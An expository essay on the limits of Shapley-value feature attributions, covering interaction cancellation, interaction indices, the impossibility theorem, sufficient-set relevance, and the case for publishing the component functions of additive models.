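Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can get an attribution of zero although it appears in several interactions, because their signs differ. A small example is

$$f(x)=x_1x_2\,(3x_3-2),$$

with the input $(1,1,1)$ and a reference point of zero. The pair $\{1,2\}$ has a dividend of −2 and the full set has a dividend of 3. Feature 1 gets $-\tfrac22+\tfrac33=0$, and so does feature 2. Feature 3 gets the whole prediction of 1. Yet setting feature 1 to 0 would wipe out the prediction.

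Some people read a Shapley value of zero as proof that a feature is irrelevant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. That may have been true of those criteria, but the values alone could not establish it.

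A feature's attributions at many inputs are better evidence of whether it matters than its attribution at one. Enouen and Liu recommend measuring a feature's overall importance by the variance of its attributions over the data. With independent features, the marginal game's dividends are uncorrelated, so this variance is the sum of $\operatorname{Var}(\theta_B)/|B|^2$ over all sets $B$ that contain the feature. Interactions cannot cancel in this sum, so it is zero only if all those dividends are zero.

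### What the additivity axiom contributes

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that these problems start with the axioms. They focus on additivity, the part of the linearity axiom about sums of games. Without it, other rules become possible, such as one that gives zero to every dummy feature and divides the total equally among the rest. For the additive version of the running example, this rule would give each feature 5/3, while Shapley's rule gives 4, 4 and −3. Additivity therefore makes Shapley's attributions informative for additive models.

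For other models, Kumar and colleagues think the axiom has no such justification, because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. Their example is a model that multiplies independent, mean-zero features. If any feature is absent, the expected product is zero, so only the full coalition has a non-zero value and each of the $d$ features gets $f(x)/d$. At the input $(10,\,0.1,\,1)$, every feature gets 1/3, whatever its size. They conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative for non-additive models as the equal split is for linear ones when assessing which changes would move the prediction most.

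The example is sound, but the conclusion is too broad. Equal shares are reasonable for this product, because replacing any one factor with its mean removes the whole effect. Most models with interactions also have main effects, which Shapley's rule does not split. In the running example, only the pair dividend of 4 is divided equally, and the attributions still differ widely.

Kumar and colleagues are right, though, about one important use of attributions, which is choosing which feature to change. Increasing the second factor from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, while increasing the first from 10 to 10.1 raises it by only 1%. The equal attributions don't show this difference.

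### Reporting the interactions as well

Interaction indices such as $n$-Shapley values, the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap assign numbers to groups of features up to a chosen size. By the recovery theorem, all three equal the dividends of a baseline or marginal game if that size is at least the model's interaction order. For the running example, the second-order indices are 4, 6 and −3 for the features and 4 for the pair $\{1,2\}$. For the additive model with the same attributions, they are 6, 8, −3 and 0, so the indices distinguish the two models.

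Interaction values can make an explanation much easier to understand. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) used them in *Faith-Shap* to explain a language model's classifications of film reviews. One review, which the model correctly classified as positive, began "I have Never forgot this movie". "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative value, but the pair had an interaction value of 0.818.

Including interactions makes the explanation longer and requires more computation. With 20 features, even a second-order index has 210 numbers instead of 20. Tsai and colleagues counted the model evaluations needed to estimate pair values to a fixed accuracy. Faith-Shap needed about 890 both for 15-word reviews and for bank marketing data with 17 features, while Shapley–Taylor needed 2,781 and 7,368 respectively. The difference is partly due to the estimation methods, which were a regression that favours sparse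 solutions for Faith-Shap and sampled feature orders for Shapley–Taylor.

A harder problem arises when the game has interactions larger than the chosen size. The natural extensions of Shapley's axioms no longer determine a unique answer, so each index adds its own rule:

- $n$-Shapley values start from ordinary attributions and add corrections for larger groups, keeping the total correct at each step.
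- Shapley–Taylor leaves groups below the maximum size at their dividends and divides all larger dividends among groups of the maximum size.
- Faith-Shap chooses the values that best fit the whole game, using the same weights as KernelSHAP.

Enouen and Liu tabulate the fraction of a larger interacting set's dividend that second-order indices assign to each feature and each pair within the set.

| Features in the set | $n$-Shapley: feature, pair | Shapley–Taylor: feature, pair | Faith-Shap: feature, pair |
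|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1/6, 1/2 | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 |
| 4 | −1/4, 1/3 | 0, 1/6 | −1/5, 3/10 |
| 10 | −2/5, 1/9 | 0, 1/45 | −8/55, 3/55 |

In the running example with the term $x_1x_2x_3$, features 1 and 3 have no pair dividend, but Shapley–Taylor gives their pair 4/3 and the other two indices give it 2, because all three indices assign part of the three-way dividend to each pair. Third-order $n$-Shapley values can become extreme. If 20 features share a single dividend, each feature gets 17/15 of it, so the single-feature values add up to almost 23 times the dividend. The 190 pair values add up to −85 times the dividend and the 1,140 triple values to about 63 times, so all the values together sum to the dividend.

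The indices can even disagree about whether features help or hinder each other. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, one person working alone produces nothing. A group of $s\ge2$ people produces $s$ units minus 0.1 for every pair in the group. With 11 people, the second-order values are:

| Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| $n$-Shapley | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |

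Tsai and colleagues prefer Faith-Shap's answer, which is close to the one unit per person and −0.1 per pair in the formula. The game's order is higher than the 2 they report, because the three indices would agree on a game of order 2. The rule that one person alone produces nothing adds dividends for groups of every size, including −3 for each group of three and −11 for the whole group. Listing all 2,047 dividends would be exact but unreadable, so a summary is necessary, and the reader has to know which index produced it.

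The attention layers in transformers, the networks behind most language models, are a built-in source of such large interactions. They take weighted averages of contributions from different words, and the weights add up to 1, so adding a word reduces the weight on the others. Suppose a layer gives equal weight to a start marker that contributes 0 and to up to three words that contribute 6 each. Its output is 0 with no words, 3 with one, 4 with two and 4.5 with three. The dividends are 3 for each word, −2 for each pair and 1.5 for the triple, and longer texts would have nonzero dividends for groups of every size. Later layers may offset some of these interactions, but the architecture does not guarantee an additive model or a low interaction order.

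### Additive models and the impossibility theorem

Even for an additive model, an exact attribution may not show whether raising a feature would raise the prediction. Kumar and colleagues give the example of $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where the single feature $x$ is standard normal. The average prediction is 0, so at $x=1$ the attribution is 2. A person with this score might try to improve it by increasing $x$, but that would lower the prediction because the curve peaks at $x=1$.

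Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. A user wants to distinguish two possible behaviours of the model near an input, such as rising or falling as feature $j$ increases. The user may apply any rule to the attributions to decide between them. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

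$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le1.$$

A coin flip reaches 1 without using the model. The result holds for every method that is both complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output. In an additive model, a linear method gives each feature the attribution of its own component. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional game to future work.

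The theorem assumes that some of the background data lies outside the small interval around the input, and that the model class is flexible enough to continue either behaviour outside that interval with straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss whether additive models are exempt, but the models constructed in their proof are sums of one-feature functions, so the result covers additive models with flexible components. In the additive version of the running example, the first component, $2x_1$, equals 2 at $x_1=1$ and 6 at $x_1=3$. We can replace it with a component that rises from 2 at $x_1=1$ to 7 at $x_1=2$, then falls by 1 per unit, so that it is again 6 at $x_1=3$. Feature 1's baseline attribution is still 4, and its marginal attribution with the two background rows used before is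 still 2. But increasing feature 1 from 3 now lowers the prediction instead of raising it.

The attribution $f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$ is the height of the curve at the input minus its average height over the background, so it contains no information about the curve's slope. For a linear component, this difference does determine the slope, unless the feature is exactly at its average.

Monotonic models are another exception. Suppose increasing a feature can only raise the prediction or only lower it, whatever the other features are, but the user does not know which. In a baseline game with $x_i>z_i$, a positive attribution then means that increasing the feature raises the prediction, with or without interactions, because all its marginal contributions have the same sign. The attribution does not give the local slope, since a monotonic curve can be flat near the input.

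### How often do attributions point the wrong way?

The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this with the one-feature models $ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the average of $x^n$ over the background is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope at $x=1$ have opposite signs for between a quarter and half of these models. The proof also needs the average of $x$ to be zero, but the stated result omits this condition.

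They then tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks and explaining 20 inputs for each dataset. One task was to decide whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, within 10% of the feature's range. The other was to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

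The first task was unnecessarily hard for Shapley values. The test compared each attribution with a threshold and ignored whether the feature was above or below its average. Even in a linear model, the attribution $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ has the opposite sign to the slope whenever $x_i$ is below average, which happens half the time if the feature is distributed symmetrically. A user who knew $x_i$ and $\mu_i$ could divide the attribution by $x_i-\mu_i$ and recover the slope exactly. The sign problem may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the reference point $z_i$ was each feature's minimum, since $x_i-z_i$ is then never negative. The poor results are a good reason not to read the sign of an attribution as advice, but they don't measure how well an informed user could do. The theorem does cover informed users, because it allows any rule.

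### From one attribution to a whole curve

Enouen and Liu reply that a Shapley value describes the height of a function at one point, so testing the function's slope requires more than one point. Their example is $\cos(2\pi x_1)+\sin(2\pi x_2)$, with both features uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Feature 1's attribution is zero at $x_1=\tfrac14$, although the cosine curve is steep there. Repeating the calculation for other values of $x_1$ traces the whole curve, which shows the slope.

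Attribution curves are provably enough to answer every question about the model if the game has no interactions for any model under consideration. For the marginal game, this covers all additive models. This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which assumes that the user has only the attributions at a single input.

With interactions, the slope of a feature's attribution curve can differ from the slope of the prediction curve. In the full running example, with $x_2=2$, feature 1's baseline attribution is $3(x_1-1)$, which rises by 3 per unit of $x_1$. The prediction rises by 4, because feature 2's attribution also rises by 1. By efficiency, summing all the attribution curves gives the prediction curve, but a user could get it much faster by calling the model at different values of $x_1$.

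Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct queries when the question is clear. They prove that if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, enough random evaluations near the input can detect a sensitive feature with any desired reliability. They estimate that when ten features are varied together, about 20,000 evaluations find a 1% change in output with over 90% probability. In an additive model, one plot of a feature's component function is enough to check that feature by itself.

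### Relevance and sufficiency

Enouen and Liu also cite Huang and Marques-Silva's *The inadequacy of Shapley values for explainability* (2023) among the works that identify cases where Shapley values provably fail. Whether attributions mislead about relevance depends on what "relevant" means. One strict, logical definition uses sufficient sets, which are sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee.

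Shapley values can assign a nonzero attribution to a feature that is irrelevant under this definition, or zero to one that is relevant. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, all four inputs are equally likely, and the input is $(1,0)$. Knowing $x_1=1$ guarantees the output, so feature 2 is irrelevant. The marginal attributions are 3/8 for feature 1 and −1/8 for feature 2, whose attribution is negative because $x_2=0$ lowers the expected output when $x_1$ is unknown. Now consider the model $x_1x_2(3x_3-2)$, with features that can be 0 or 1. All three features are needed to guarantee the prediction of 1 at $(1,1,1)$, but features 1 and 2 have baseline attributions of zero.

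Exact Shapley attributions are correct for the games they are computed on, but they don't identify which facts were enough to settle a decision. They average changes relative to a background, and a set of facts is sufficient only if it guarantees the decision. Someone who wants to know which facts were enough needs to compute sufficient sets instead.

In an additive model, explaining the score instead of the label removes half of the conflict. When features can vary freely, the score is guaranteed to stay the same only if every feature with a non-constant component is fixed. The irrelevant features are therefore exactly those with constant components, and their attributions are always zero. A relevant feature can still get zero attribution at a particular input, as in the cosine example.

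### True to the model, wrong about the world

An attribution that is exact for the model can still mislead about what causes the outcome in the real world. If two features always move together and only one causes the outcome, a fitted model may use the other. Its exact marginal attributions will then credit a feature that has no effect on the outcome. Changing that feature would change the model's prediction but not the outcome.

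Attributions can also be exact for the chosen game but misleading about the model's decisions in practice. KernelSHAP evaluates models on unrealistic combinations of feature values, and Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this in an attack. The attackers built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations, so the explanations looked fair. An additive model cannot hide discrimination this way, because recognising an unrealistic combination requires a term that depends on more than one feature.

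People may misunderstand an attribution or get no help from it, and more accurate computation would not fix either problem. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. An experiment by Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct.

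### Publishing the component functions

If a model is additive, its owner can publish the component functions and the intercept. Readers can then compute any prediction, see where each curve rises or falls, and work out the attributions for any reference point, or for any background if they know how each feature is distributed in it. They can't do any of this for other inputs with only one set of attributions. In the additive version of the running example, the functions $2x_1$, $x_2^2$ and $-3x_3$ are far more useful than the attributions 4, 4 and −3.

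Plotting enough attributions against the feature's value traces the same curves, but common summaries discard their shape. Enouen and Liu criticise the beeswarm plot, which places all of a feature's attributions along one line and shows the feature's value only by colour. A curve that rises and falls repeatedly therefore appears as a mixture of colours.

Heat maps can show pair terms. In Enouen and Liu's bike-rental data, the effect of the hour depends strongly on whether it is a working day. Their additive model with interactions shows this pattern directly. In a plot of SHAP values for the black-box network, the pattern is recognisable but mixed with other effects. The model with interactions was also slightly more accurate than the network.

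There are good reasons not to rely on published functions alone:

- A long list of functions is hard to read. A pairwise model with 20 features can have 190 heat maps.
- Pair terms are not unique. The publisher has to state how the main effects and interactions were separated and which data were used for centring.
- A lender may want to keep its scoring formula secret. Attributions protect it only partly, because each exact attribution from an additive model reveals one point on a centred curve.
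- A transparent model does not guarantee better decisions. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing its large mistakes.

The third reason may justify withholding the functions from the public, but not from an auditor or regulator. The other reasons concern presentation and apply at least as strongly to attributions, which also combine pair terms and depend on a background. The functions should therefore be the main documentation for an additive or pairwise model used in important decisions.

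Attributions are still useful for a person who wants a short account of one decision. In an additive model, each attribution can be shown on the plot of its feature's curve. A dot marks the person's value on the curve, a horizontal line marks the curve's background average, and the vertical distance between them is the attribution. The person can also see what the attribution leaves out, such as whether a slightly higher value would have helped.
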